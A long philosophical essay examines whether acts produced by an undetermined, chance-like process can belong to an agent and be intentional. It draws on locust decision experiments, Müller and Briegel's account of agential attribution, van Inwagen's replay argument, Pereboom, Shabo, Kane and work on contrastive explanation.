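# Can an agent that acts by chance act intentionally?

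## What it means to attribute a chance act to an agent

To attribute an event to an agent is to count it as something the agent did, and not merely as something its body took part in. Some agents, possibly all, arrive at their acts by a stochastic process, in which the same starting state can lead to different results, each with some probability. When they do, nothing explains why the agent took one step and not another. Philosophers disagree about whether such an act still belongs to the agent and whether it can be intentional.

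In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) placed desert locusts and fruit flies in a virtual white landscape with two identical black pillars. Both species tend to head for tall, high-contrast shapes, which may signal vegetation or a place to land. Most of the insects moved along a line between the pillars until the pillars stood a certain angle apart in their view, roughly 90 degrees for locusts and 110 for flies, then turned sharply towards one at random. Sridhar and colleagues had predicted this turn from a model in which groups of neurons that represent the two directions compete. Near the critical angle, the competition becomes so sensitive that a tiny difference in activity, such as one produced by neural noise, can decide it. On this account, a locust that ended up at the left pillar could have ended up at the right one.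 This raises the question of whether going left was something the locust did or something that happened to it because of noise in its nervous system.

About 30 per cent of the insects, however, headed straight for one pillar from the start. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that some of these may have a fixed individual bias to one side, in which case chance had little to do with their choice of pillar. No experiment of this sort could establish indeterminism, the thesis that more than one future is really possible from the present state of the world. As Müller and Briegel (2018) note in *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism*, anyone who looks back finds only the one possibility that came about. The philosophical question is therefore what would follow, for the locust or for a person, if the turn really was open.

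### Three kinds of attribution

Thomas Müller, a philosopher, and Hans Briegel, a physicist, distinguish three kinds of attribution using the example of a passenger on a crowded bus who steps on another's toes. If the passenger was pushed and could not help stumbling, the event is attributed to them only causally, because their body did the damage. If they meant to hurt the other passenger, or to warn them of a pickpocket, the attribution is moral and brings blame or praise. Agential attribution lies between these two. It applies when the passenger was distracted and did not intend to step on anyone, but the movement was under their control and they could have avoided it. In that case the passenger did it, whatever the moral verdict. The victim's reaction, including whether they demand or accept an apology, depends on which kind of attribution applies.

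The same distinction applies to a cat. An owner who wants less hair on the carpet works directly on the cat's body, by brushing it or changing its diet. To keep the cat off the keyboard, the owner tries to teach it, which makes sense only for a creature that wants some things and not others and can change what it does after feedback. Among humans, agential attribution is harder to find without moral judgment, because people expect care from one another. Absent-mindedness therefore attracts some blame, and so can a cough at a concert if the person knew they had a cold. Müller and Briegel give a clearer human example, a swimming lesson in which the trainer comments on how the pupil moves and morality hardly enters.

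Agential attribution is the right kind to consider when asking about chance. Causal attribution is too weak a standard, because a bomb with an undetermined trigger makes a causal difference but nobody considers it an agent. Moral attribution is too demanding, because it excludes cats and locusts. It also depends on agential attribution, since a passenger can hardly deserve blame for the stepping unless the stepping was something they did. If chance prevents an act from being the agent's, it therefore also prevents the agent from being to blame for it. But an act can be the agent's without the agent being to blame, and Müller and Briegel leave open whether chance raises a further problem for moral responsibility that it does not raise for agency. From here on, "attribution" alone means agential attribution.

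Müller and Briegel also propose some conditions that separate an agent's act from the mere behaviour of its body. The agent must make a causal difference. It must be able to respond to a given situation in more than one way, which excludes the thermostat. The way it varies its responses must be flexible and open to learning, which excludes the lottery machine, even though it is unpredictable. And what it does must make sense for the agent itself, as finding food does for a hungry cat. They admit that this last condition is vague and hardest to apply to artefacts.

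A young frog tadpole shows why these conditions matter. When touched, it bends unpredictably to the left or right and swims off, even when experimenters have disconnected its midbrain and forebrain. *From decision to action* (Ferrario, Palyanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a computer model in which excitation builds up on both sides of the hindbrain, and the first side to reach a threshold starts the swim. The unpredictability may well be useful, since a predator cannot tell which way the tadpole will go. Still, the bend looks more like a reflex with a random direction than like the cat's occupation of the keyboard. Chance in the process does not make a movement an act, but it is harder to say whether chance can stop a movement from being one.

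### Intentional action

An intentional action is one that an agent does for a reason or with an aim, under its own guidance. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gives one of the two accounts of this idea that dominate the modern literature. She defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, and it does begin with a question people ask each other. The question does not apply if the person can say "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason". So someone who takes the left of two identical mugs for no particular reason has still acted intentionally.

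That result favours chance acts, but not every act could be done for no reason. Anscombe argues that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, the question "Why?" would not exist, and neither would intentional action. Choosing a mug for no reason counts as intentional because the person makes other choices for reasons. The test also fits animals badly, since they cannot answer questions. Anscombe discusses intention in animals but denies that they express intentions. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) examines this position alongside Wittgenstein's remarks on the subject.

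In a 1963 paper, the first in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), Davidson argues that an agent who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards acts of some kind (a desire, a value, a sense of duty) and a belief that this act is of that kind. Together these make up the primary reason, which causes the act. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason, so an account of acting for a reason has to explain the difference between merely having the reason and acting because of it. Davidson takes this "because" to be the "because" of ordinary causation.

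The reason makes sense of the act only under some descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, and his wish for light explains it as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler. Davidson adds that wants are general. Indefinitely many acts, differing in timing and manner, would satisfy the man's wish for light. Reasons thus leave much of what happens unspecified even where chance plays no part. If a person wants to reach either of two identical pillars, belief and desire make exactly as much sense of going left as of going right.

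An act can be attributable to an agent without being intentional. Davidson gives the example of spilling coffee, which I may do intentionally. If I instead tip out the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, spilling the coffee is still my action, though I did not do it intentionally. If somebody jogs my hand, the spill is not my action. On Davidson's view, a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description, so a person can act unintentionally only by doing something intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents this priority of intentional action as part of the standard conception, along with the objection that some simple organisms seem to be agents although they have no beliefs or desires.

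Müller and Briegel do not give intentional action priority in their account of agency. For them, even wiggling one's toes in a dull meeting is an exercise of agency. They deliberately avoid the word "intention" because a strong tradition treats intentions as objects of moral assessment, though they do not deny that animals may have them. If their argument succeeds, it shows that an act involving chance can belong to an agent, but a further argument would be needed to show that such an act can be intentional.

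### Plain and contrastive explanation

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis distinguished plain explanations of why an event happened from contrastive explanations of why it happened rather than a named alternative. He held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Chance events have causal histories, as other events do. According to *The Explanation of Chance Events* (1999), Lewis wanted to use the distinction to avoid a choice that quantum mechanics seemed to require, between giving up a great many ordinary explanations and changing the concept of chance. Neither is necessary if chance events have plain explanations and lack only contrastive ones.

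Müller and Briegel carry this over to action. If it was really possible at some moment that an event would happen, and really possible that it would not, then by definition nothing at that moment was sufficient for either outcome. The event may still have an explanation. In their example, a cat on the floor beside a sunny desk may jump up or walk away. It remembers its owner brushing it off the desk, and it walks away. The memory explains why the cat walked away, even though it could have jumped.

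Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that it is untenable to grant that undetermined outcomes have explanations but deny that they have contrastive ones. His disagreement with Müller and Briegel may be smaller than it sounds, because they rule out only a *full* contrastive explanation, one that would have guaranteed the outcome. A factor could still have favoured one outcome without guaranteeing it. The locust between identical pillars is a harder case for both sides, because nothing in the situation even favours the left one.

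We can look for an explanation at three levels: the single internal step, the whole action, and the standing tendency. In Müller and Briegel's toy version of the cat story, with even odds at every branch in the cat's memory, the cat ends up jumping six times in seven and walking away once in seven. When it walks away, its memory of being brushed off explains the action. But we can give only a probability for why that memory came up at that moment, when the cat might have jumped instead. A cat that has learned from experience usually jumps because its owner has often rewarded it for jumping. An opponent who points to the unexplained step and a defender who points to the well-explained tendency can each be right about that level, but they still have to settle which level attribution depends on.

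### The dilemma of agency

If the past had already settled what an agent would do, perhaps long before its birth, the agent seems to make no difference to what happens. If the past left the matter open, chance rather than the agent seems to determine the outcome. Philosophers know this problem best from the debate on free will, where *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that even if determinism did exclude free will, it is "far from obvious how indeterminism would help". But the problem doesn't depend on blame or conscious deliberation, and it applies to a cat as much as to a person.

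Whether agency is compatible with determinism is logically independent of whether it is compatible with indeterminism. One can hold that agency is possible under both, under only one of them, or under neither. Müller and Briegel complain that the literature treats the two questions unequally, since the view that freedom is compatible with determinism is called "compatibilism" while the corresponding view about indeterminism has no name. But the question about indeterminism matters to compatibilists too, because many of them don't want human agency to depend on what physicists discover. They can avoid that only by explaining how an agent could still act if determinism turned out to be false.

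Views on whether a chance act can be attributed to an agent range from denial to the claim that chance can be part of what an agent is. Defenders of the luck objection hold that an undetermined choice is a matter of luck and so not under the agent's control. In his replay argument, Peter van Inwagen adds that rerunning the choice many times would show it to be mere chance. Others reply that acting for a reason is enough, even if the reason does not explain why the agent chose one act over another. Robert Kane and Alfred Mele, as Müller and Briegel read them, begin with a largely deterministic agent and look for the right place in its deliberation to allow chance. Daniel Dennett ties belief, desire and intention to patterns of behaviour that an observer can predict by assuming the agent has these states. Müller and Briegel give chance the largest role. In projective simulation, the model they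 rely on, every act results from a random walk through the agent's memory, and they hold that the act is the agent's own because the agent's learning history has shaped the walk.

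## The argument that chance leaves the agent no part in the act

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observed that actions end almost as soon as they begin, while people last. We can therefore attribute an action to a person only if it comes from something lasting in them, such as their character. Otherwise, a man who has committed a horrid crime is as innocent afterwards as on the day he was born. Hume was writing about blame, but his reason for excusing the man is that the crime did not come from him. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* counts Hume among the early sources of the luck objection.

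R. E. Hobart, the pen name of the philosopher Dickinson S. Miller, went further. In *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, Hobart (1934) argued that the dispute between free will and determinism never had any basis, because free will requires determinism. When we reproach ourselves for negligence, we ascribe a bad trait to ourselves at the time of the act, and so we treat the act as coming from the self. For Hobart, this means that the self determined the act. According to a commentary from Pomona College, he reasoned that a person acts only if some element of their psychology causes their body to move, so an uncaused movement cannot be their action. Hobart thought that people resist this conclusion because they lack analytical imagination. According to *Hobart*, the University of St Andrews' outline of the paper, he compared them to peasants who saw how a locomotive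 worked and still insisted that there must be a horse inside.

Hobart's argument works against acts that have no cause in the agent, but not against acts whose causes leave the outcome open. Moore borrows an example from Christopher Hitchcock in which two gunmen fire at a vase, each with an even chance of hitting it. One hits and the other misses. The shot that hit caused the vase to break, even though it might have missed. In the same way, timidity could cause someone to keep quiet at a meeting even if there was a real chance that they would speak. Their silence would come from something lasting in them, as Hume required, without being determined.

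### The replay argument

Peter van Inwagen is a libertarian, meaning that he believes free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. He also thinks that free will is a mystery, because he cannot see how it could be compatible with indeterminism either. He calls the older argument the *Mind* argument, after the journal that published Hobart's paper and others like it. In the wording that Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) reproduces, its proponents hold that a chance act, "if an event that occurs by chance can be called an act", cannot be under its agent's control. The conclusion concerns freedom, but the quoted clause also raises the question of whether a chance event can be attributed to the agent as an act.

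Van Inwagen's own version dates from 2000, and Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020) quote it at length in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth. Nothing determines her choice, and she tells the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in one minute earlier and lets events unfold again. He does this a thousand times while observers watch. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth, and van Inwagen thinks the proportion of runs in which she tells the truth will almost certainly settle towards some value. In his simplest case that value is about a half, with 493 truths and 508 lies in 1,001 runs.

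Observers who had watched 726 reruns would inevitably have the impression that the outcome of the 727th would be due to chance. The 727th is no different from the others or from the original run, and reruns that God adds later cannot change what the original run was like. So it was a matter of chance that Alice told the truth, even if God never reran anything.

*A New Role for Rollbacks* points out that the reruns support only the first half of this argument. In that half, van Inwagen concludes that Alice's telling the truth had a definite objective probability, one that does not reflect anyone's ignorance. In the second half, he infers that an act with such a probability is a mere matter of chance and therefore not free. This inference is the crucial premise, and the reruns add only a strong impression that it is correct. To conclude that the act isn't Alice's, the argument needs a further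 premise, that what is a mere matter of chance is nobody's doing. The story doesn't support that premise, since Alice lies or tells the truth in every rerun.

Van Inwagen tried to support his premise with an example about promising. Your best friend is running for office and begs you to keep quiet about something discreditable in his past. You know there is an objective probability of 0.43 that you will talk and 0.57 that you will keep silent. Van Inwagen thinks you could not in good conscience promise to keep silent. But people who believe they are able to do something are in a position to promise it, so he concludes that you should not regard yourself as able to keep silent.

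Widerker and Schnall (2015), in *On the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, reply that you may be in no position to promise because you have not made up your mind. An undecided voter cannot promise to vote for a candidate, though the voter is able to do so. They add that uncertainty alone can rule out a promise. Suppose you own two identical-looking cars, only one of which works, and you do not know which one you are getting into. You cannot promise anyone a lift, although nothing about either car is undetermined. The promising example therefore fails to show that chance takes away an ability. According to *A New Role for Rollbacks*, van Inwagen later conceded that this argument has severe problems.

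### Whether the reruns would settle

In *Free Acts and Chance*, Buchak attacks the first half of the replay argument. Van Inwagen expects the proportion to settle because of the law of large numbers. Under this law, if independent trials all have the same probability *p* of success, the chance that the observed proportion of successes differs from *p* by more than any given positive margin approaches zero as the number of trials grows. The law applies only to trials that already have such a probability. Tosses of a biased coin do, but van Inwagen cannot assume that Alice's choices do, because that is what he set out to establish.

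The set-up allows a series in which the proportion of lies never settles. Alice might lie in the first rerun, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then keep swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Buchak adds that nothing in the set-up makes such a series unlikely.

This objection seems to me decisive against the first half, but it does not refute the second. Buchak argues that a libertarian can believe in free acts while denying that they have definite probabilities. Anyone who describes the agent as stochastic from the start can't use this reply. Müller and Briegel give their cat a definite probability of jumping, so they have to answer van Inwagen's crucial premise directly.

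An unsettled series probably would not give Alice a larger part in what happens either. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results of the reruns: the proportion settles somewhere between 0 and 1, all the choices are the same, or the proportion never settles. If Alice is in exactly the same state before every run, the swings in Buchak's series are as hard to trace to her as a steady proportion of one half would be.

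Widerker and Schnall question both halves of van Inwagen's argument. They argue that an undetermined choice depends on Alice every time, so for all anyone knows she would tell the truth in every rerun. They also deny that observers would form van Inwagen's impression. They think someone who watched Alice deliberate and then speak would take each rerun to be up to her, and that the critic must show that this is a mistake. This is a fair reply to van Inwagen, since he offers little more than an impression himself.

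But their view draws on how people experience their own decisions, as things they do rather than thoughts that simply occur to them, and a locust can't report any such experience. They also hold that a decision is an act because of its intrinsic character and needs no cause. Those who agree with Davidson that reasons cause the acts they explain will not accept this.

Bernáth and Tőzsér give a better reason for the crucial premise than an impression. They ask why the proportion would stabilize, if it did. Two tosses of a fair coin can come out in four ways. Two of these contain one head and one tail and only one contains two heads, so an even split is twice as likely as two heads. This explanation works only if chance selects among the four. If somebody decided how each toss would land, we could not tell what to expect by counting the possible patterns. Similarly, if Alice herself settles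 what happens in each rerun, she also settles the whole pattern and the proportion, leaving nothing for the probability to explain.

Bernáth and Tőzsér argue against Timothy O'Connor, who holds that an act can have a probability and still be under the agent's control. O'Connor says that if the probability that he will join his students at the pub is 0.8, we can predict how often he would go on many similar occasions, but he settles what he does on each one. If Bernáth and Tőzsér are right, he must give up either the probability or the control.

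Many libertarians give up the second and see no harm in doing so. On their view, a free decision could be the outcome of a small chance process in the brain, provided that the agent's desires, beliefs and character caused that process in the right way.

### The disappearing agent

Derk Pereboom thinks that throwing the die is not enough. *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection* describes an agent whose moral motives favour one decision and whose equally strong self-interested motives favour the opposite one. He is arguing against the view that actions are caused only by events, such as the agent's having a certain desire or belief at a certain time. On that view, everything that could influence her decision leaves both options equally probable, and nothing else could settle which one occurs. So nothing about the agent settles it, and she metaphorically disappears at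 the point where we expect her to settle the matter. Pereboom's argument does not depend on imagining the decision rerun, and he uses the exact balance of motives only as a clear case.

Pereboom uses "settling" to mean determining which option occurs, though not necessarily by causing it, and making the difference to which one occurs. Randolph Clarke replies that the agent does settle the matter, by making the decision. Pereboom answers with an example from Mark Balaguer. Ralph is torn between staying in Mayberry and moving to New York, and he decides to move. His wish to star on Broadway, and his belief that moving would help, caused the decision. But his wish to marry Robbi Anna, who is in Mayberry, could equally have caused the opposite decision, and nothing in Ralph selected between them. It is trivially true that the matter is settled once he has decided, but the decision does not cause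 itself. Philosophers who hold that control consists in causing things therefore cannot count the decision's occurrence as an exercise of control.

Read literally, Pereboom's own account of settling counts Ralph's decision as settled. Pereboom wants to allow that agents in a deterministic world can settle what they do, so he offers a sufficient condition that covers them: an agent settles whether an action occurs if certain reasons of hers cause it and the absence of those reasons would not have caused it. Ralph's decision meets this condition, because his wish for Broadway caused it and the absence of that wish would not have. Pereboom could reply that settling also requires determining the outcome. But then, for anyone who believes that only events are causes, no undetermined decision could count as settled, and Balaguer and Clarke have no reason to accept so strong a requirement.

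Pereboom concedes that the agent would have a part in the act if agents could cause things as substances, over and above the events that involve them. He doubts that they can do so freely in a world with probabilistic laws. If the physical components of many possible actions each have a probability of about 0.32, we should expect about 32 per cent of those components to occur. If free agents independently settled every case, it would be a wild coincidence for their choices to match that figure.

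Pereboom's main conclusion is that the agent lacks the control that moral responsibility requires. He is open to the idea that agency survives, so Clarke suggests "fading agent" as a better name. A more general form of the objection threatens agency itself. David Velleman identifies the agent's role in action with a desire to act in accordance with the best reasons. Pereboom argues that, on this account, Ralph cannot act at all when his reasons are equally strong, because the desire cannot favour either option.

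But Pereboom considers the general objection weaker, because it depends on an exact balance of reasons. Those who explain action by deterministic causation among events can say that such a balance is rare, and that when it happens the agent uses a psychological device that works like a throw of the dice. Pereboom accepts that this view remains viable. If it is, an agent can act on the device's result without settling the outcome, and the objection does not show that chance prevents attribution.

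### The No Guidance Argument

In *The Two-Stage Luck Objection*, Shabo (2018) avoids the disputed notions of control and settling. He calls an outcome truly random if an alternative was possible, both outcomes had a substantial probability, neither would have been anomalous, and nothing explains why this outcome occurred apart from the probabilities and whatever accounts for them. The probabilities need not have exact values, so Buchak's objection does not apply.

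In Shabo's example, Christine is considering a bet on a machine that will randomly enter one of two states. She stands to gain a great deal, but placing the bet would seriously breach her duties to people whose interests she must protect. Given everything in her mind, she has a 0.55 probability of accepting and a 0.45 probability of declining. She accepts, for self-interested reasons, and switches on the machine. In the first stage of his argument, Shabo concludes that her choice was as random as the machine's state. We cannot cite her desires and beliefs to explain why she accepted, given those probabilities, because their whole influence on the choice was in setting the probabilities.

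The second stage, the No Guidance Argument, is meant to show why this matters. Christine is morally responsible for accepting only if we can reasonably hold her to the expectation that she decline. That is reasonable only if we can also expect her to guide her choice by that standard, which means declining at least partly because she believes she ought to. We can expect such guidance only if her belief could influence how her torn state is resolved. Since the outcome is truly random, her belief has no such influence. Shabo concludes that Christine is not directly responsible for her choice.

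One could reply that if Christine had declined, her belief that she ought to decline would have been among the causes. Shabo agrees, but says the belief would have counted as effective only because she happened to decline, so having it gave her no means of making sure that she did. The belief might have had more influence earlier, but Christine is blamed for the choice she made while torn, so Shabo thinks that guidance must be possible in that state.

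The argument depends on the premise that guidance requires influence over how the torn state turns out. Christine's belief lacks this influence by the definition of a truly random outcome. But the belief was one of the states that gave declining its probability of 0.45, and Shabo requires it to have some further influence once the probabilities are set. Anyone who thinks that making an act more likely is already a way of guiding it will reject this requirement. Shabo's talk of means does not refute them, but it does show that they must accept that two people can be guided equally well by the same standard even though only one of them complies.

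Shabo grants that Christine's choice is an action and that she acts for her reasons, so he is not arguing against attribution. But his argument can be adapted, because an intentional action has to be under the agent's guidance. Suppose a swimming pupil is trying to keep one elbow high, and whether the elbow rises on a given stroke is truly random, given everything about the pupil at that moment. By Shabo's reasoning, the pupil cannot ensure that it rises on that stroke. If an act is intentional only when the agent can guide which of the possible acts occurs, then the pupil did not raise the elbow intentionally, even though they were trying to. Shabo does not defend this premise about guidance, which is close to the demand for a contrastive explanation.

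### Physical processes that the agent does not control

Moore focuses on the agent's neurons rather than the agent's reasons. He argues that physical processes in the brain cause an action without determining it, that the agent has no control over those processes, and that someone who has no control over a cause has no control over its effect. He concludes that the action is a matter of luck for the agent.

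To support the claim that agents do not control these chance processes, Moore begins with events outside the brain. Nobody controlled whether a particular atom in remote space decayed billions of years ago, and nobody controls the position of an electron somewhere on Earth today. The opening of calcium channels at the end of a neuron, which leads to the release of chemical signals to other cells, follows the same laws as everything else. A person does not control it just because it happens inside their head. People cannot detect these channels by introspection and would not know how to adjust them if they could. The argument applies directly to the locust between two pillars, if noise in its neurons determined which way it turned.

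Balaguer answers that the decision and the physical events are identical, so if the events settled the outcome, the decision did too. Moore replies that this gives the agent only passive control, the kind an empty runaway car has over whether it hits a street light. Active control would require the ability to steer the process, and an agent does not gain that ability by being identical with the process.

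The comparison with the car suits a single event in a neuron, but it is less apt for a whole agent who notices things, wants things and adjusts to them. The argument also proves more than Hume or Hobart could accept. People have no more control over their calcium channels in a deterministic world than in an indeterministic one, and they have none over the distant past that would determine what the channels do. Moore acknowledges this parallel and points out that those who reconcile free will with determinism face the same problem. If lack of control always passes from causes to effects, neither chance acts nor determined acts are ours. Hobart holds that acts are ours because our character determines them, so he would have to reject that principle and could not use it against chance.

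### Owning the tendency but not the outcome

Someone who accepts these arguments can still attribute a good deal to the agent. In Shabo's example, Christine's greed and scruples made the probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and a more scrupulous person would have been less likely to accept. Her tendency to accept such bets comes from something lasting in her, so it meets Hume's condition. On this position, however, the fact that she accepted this time cannot be attributed to her.

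Shabo's description of the machine shows what we could still attribute to an agent if this argument is right. Christine's switching the machine on explains why it went into one state or the other, but not why it went into the first. Likewise, the locust's attraction to tall dark shapes explains why it ended up at one of the two pillars, but not why it went to the left one, so we can attribute only the former to the locust. We can also attribute to the cat its habit of jumping onto the desk, but not this afternoon's jump.

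This division makes it hard to say what the cat has a habit of doing. A habit of jumping is a habit of doing something, yet on this view no particular jump is something the cat does. A defender of the position could answer that the cat has a disposition to produce jumps with a certain frequency, but a loaded die has the same kind of disposition to produce sixes, and nobody thinks that the die does anything.

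## Acting for a reason when nothing explains the choice over its rival

Ruth likes vanilla and chocolate ice cream about equally. She can have one scoop, and she takes vanilla. If a friend asks why, she can say that she likes vanilla, and that would ordinarily be a good enough answer. But suppose that nothing in her or around her had settled which flavour she would take, so that she could have taken chocolate at that moment. Her liking for vanilla explains why she took vanilla, but it doesn't seem to explain why she took it rather than chocolate, since she likes chocolate about as much.

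Some philosophers still think Ruth's answer is enough. She had a reason to take vanilla and acted on it, so in their view the act itself is hers, not only the tendency behind it. Their opponents think that an act with only a plain explanation is outside the agent's control.

### The demand to exclude the alternative

*The demand for contrastive explanations* (Elzein 2018) credits Alfred Mele with perhaps the most forceful version of the opponents' argument. Joe decides at a certain moment to do something. In another possible world with the same past and laws of nature, he decides at that moment not to do it. Mele writes that if nothing about Joe's powers, capacities, states of mind or moral character accounts for the difference, then the difference seems to be just a matter of luck. The same argument applies to Ruth and a second Ruth who takes chocolate. Unlike the replay argument, this comparison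 needs only one other world, so it doesn't matter whether the results of many reruns would settle towards a fixed proportion.

Mele offers the case as a puzzle for libertarians to solve. He does not endorse the conclusion that luck of this kind destroys control, and compares himself to a believer in God who studies the problem of evil hoping to encourage answers to it.

The argument also has a gap if we read it as an attack on control. Mele calls the difference between two worlds a matter of luck, but that difference isn't something Ruth does in either world. She takes vanilla in one and chocolate in the other. To conclude that she lacks control over taking vanilla, we need a further premise that connects control with an explanation of the difference.

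Michael Almeida and Mark Bernstein (2003) discuss John, who resists a temptation. Whatever explains why he resisted is consistent with his having given in, so we know why he resisted but not why he resisted rather than giving in. They argue that control over an action requires both the power to perform it and the power not to perform the alternative.

Ruth seems to have both powers, since she can take vanilla and thereby avoid taking chocolate. Almeida and Bernstein must therefore mean something stronger, perhaps that some fact about her before the choice has to rule out chocolate. But this requirement would assume the conclusion they set out to show, that anyone who could still go either way lacks control.

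Ishtiyaque Haji makes a related demand that a difference in prior reasons or motives account for the difference in choice. Elzein reads him as asking for a contrastive explanation. He could also be read as requiring Ruth to do something beforehand that ensures she takes vanilla, but Elzein's reading is more charitable, because no agent could meet that requirement, whether or not its world is determined. Christopher Franklin objects that the earlier act would also need to be under Ruth's control, so she would have to ensure it by a still earlier act, and so on without end.

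### Kane's two efforts

Robert Kane denies that responsibility for a choice depends on a contrastive explanation of it. His basic condition, in *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (Kane 2009), is that to be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of it. If a man's character was sufficient for his crime, he is ultimately responsible for the crime only if he helped to form that character by earlier acts. Those acts might have had sufficient causes too, and the series would run back forever unless some of his acts had no sufficient cause. Kane calls these undetermined acts self-forming actions. He thinks they are fairly rare, and that we can do many other things of our own free will even though our existing character determines them.

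Self-forming actions occur when a person is torn between competing motives. Kane's example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and call for help out of conscience, but she also wants to go on out of ambition. Kane supposes that two connected networks of neurons represent these motives and interfere with each other. The conflict makes her brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events in single neurons. She chooses when one of the networks reaches a threshold, and nothing determines which one will.

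Kane uses simpler cases to show that this leaves the choice hers. A husband in a rage swings his arm at his wife's glass tabletop, and undetermined events in his nerves leave open whether he will hit it hard enough to break it. If the glass breaks, he can hardly say that chance broke it, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. Similarly, someone who solves a mathematical problem despite random noise in the brain has still solved it.

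The husband has only one aim, however, so he fails if the table survives. Kane argues that the businesswoman is trying to make the moral choice and the selfish one at the same time, with each effort hindering the other. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for a reason she had, and she will accept the result as her own resolution of the conflict. Kane says she has plural voluntary control, meaning that she can bring about either option on purpose, for her own reasons, without anyone forcing her.

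Kane adds that the indeterminism is a property of the effort, which continues until the choice is made, and not a chance event that follows the effort and decides the matter. He concedes that the indeterminism reduces the woman's control over each of the things she is trying to do. But the resistance comes from her own will, because her own wish to get to the meeting hinders her from helping.

The doubled effort is the most disputed part of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people try to decide whether to do something, and that it is unclear what trying to decide to do it would mean. Trying to make two obviously incompatible choices at the same moment also seems irrational. Another objection is that the husband breaks the table freely only if his effort to break it was free, so Kane must also explain what makes the efforts free. Kane replies that earlier free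 choices shaped them, but this does not help with a person's earliest free choices. The objection about free efforts matters less for whether a choice can be attributed to the agent, because that requires the effort to be something the agent does but not to be free in Kane's demanding sense.

Kane later gave up the claim that the agent makes matching efforts for both options. *Should Kane Abandon the Symmetry of Efforts of Will* concludes that the drawbacks of this change outweigh its benefit. The change makes the agent look less irrational, but it raises a more pervasive worry about luck and removes the unconditional ability to choose otherwise, which most libertarians want to keep.

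Ruth's case shows why Kane wanted two efforts. At the counter, she wants one of the flavours she likes and isn't struggling both to take vanilla and to take chocolate. The comparison with the husband therefore supports only the claim that she succeeded in getting ice cream she likes. If she had not yet aimed at vanilla in particular, taking it was not the success of an earlier attempt. We can still say that she took vanilla because she liked it, and that she would not react to the scoop in her hand as though someone had put it there. This part of Kane's reply doesn't need two efforts, but it relies on the plain explanation alone.

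### Levy's dilemma

Neil Levy argued in *Contrastive Explanations: A Dilemma for Libertarians* (2005) that Kane cannot do without contrastive explanations. Chance between our reasons and our decisions seems to give us only the power to choose irrationally. Libertarians such as Kane avoid this result by focusing on cases in which the agent has good reasons for each option, so that she chooses rationally whatever she does. Critics then ask for a contrastive explanation, which would show why she chose one option rather than the other. If Kane accepts that he owes one, he has none to give. If he replies that responsibility doesn't require one, Levy thinks the reply proves too much, because it also makes agents responsible for actions they could equally well have chosen but didn't.

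Neil Campbell reports a version of this charge aimed at the double effort. If the businesswoman is responsible because of what she tries to do, and she tries to do two things, she seems to be responsible for both.

I don't think the charge succeeds against attribution. Ruth did not take chocolate, so we cannot attribute that act to her. If she had taken chocolate, the act would have been hers for the same sort of reason, but that tells us nothing about what she has done. The version of the charge about trying does concern something that happened. On Kane's view, a businesswoman who goes on to her meeting did try to help, and we can attribute that attempt to her. But she did not help, just as an assassin who misses has not killed anyone.

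Blame is harder to account for. Two women could make exactly the same pair of efforts, and chance alone could determine that one abandoned a victim and the other did not. Anyone who finds that intolerable will find Levy's argument persuasive, though the same objection applies to two assassins, one of whom misses because of a gust of wind.

The rest of the dilemma depends on the claim that Kane cannot offer a contrastive explanation. Whether that claim is true depends on what such an explanation must contain.

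### What a contrastive explanation has to contain

Peter Lipton (1991) proposed the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must name a cause of P and show that what led to Q's not happening included no counterpart to that cause. A counterpart is whatever would have been related to Q as the named cause is to P. Ruth took vanilla (P) rather than chocolate (Q) and her liking for vanilla caused her to take it, so the counterpart is her liking for chocolate. Her liking for vanilla fails the condition because she likes chocolate too, but it would meet the condition if chocolate made her ill.

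Almeida and Bernstein use the condition in the same way. Someone with a job offer from only one school can cite that offer to explain why they went there rather than elsewhere, but someone with equally attractive offers from two schools cannot cite the offer they accepted to explain why they chose that school over the other.

But the condition does not mention determinism or probability. Suppose Ruth likes vanilla far more than chocolate, but still has a one-in-five chance of taking chocolate on any visit. Today she takes vanilla. Her strong liking for vanilla was among the causes, and she has no equally strong liking for chocolate. Her preference seems to pass Lipton's test, although nothing determined her choice. The original case has no contrastive explanation because she likes the two flavors equally, which could also be true in a deterministic world.

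Randolph Clarke defended contrastive explanations of undetermined choices in *Contrastive Rational Explanation of Free Choice* (1996). A contrastive explanation is rational when it cites the agent's reasons, as in "She took vanilla rather than chocolate because she likes it much better." This leaves open that she might have taken chocolate, but such explanations work only when she does what her reasons favour. On the one visit in five when she takes chocolate, her stronger liking for vanilla counts against what she did. If she likes both equally, her likings don't explain why she took one rather than the other.

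Hitchcock has a proposal that could cover these cases too. The same events lie in Ruth's past whether she takes vanilla or chocolate, but they play different causal roles. Only her liking for the flavor she takes is active in producing the choice. We can therefore say that she took vanilla rather than chocolate because her liking for vanilla moved her and her liking for chocolate did not. Elzein notes that Lipton's condition rules out this explanation, since her liking for chocolate is still part of the history even when it has no effect.

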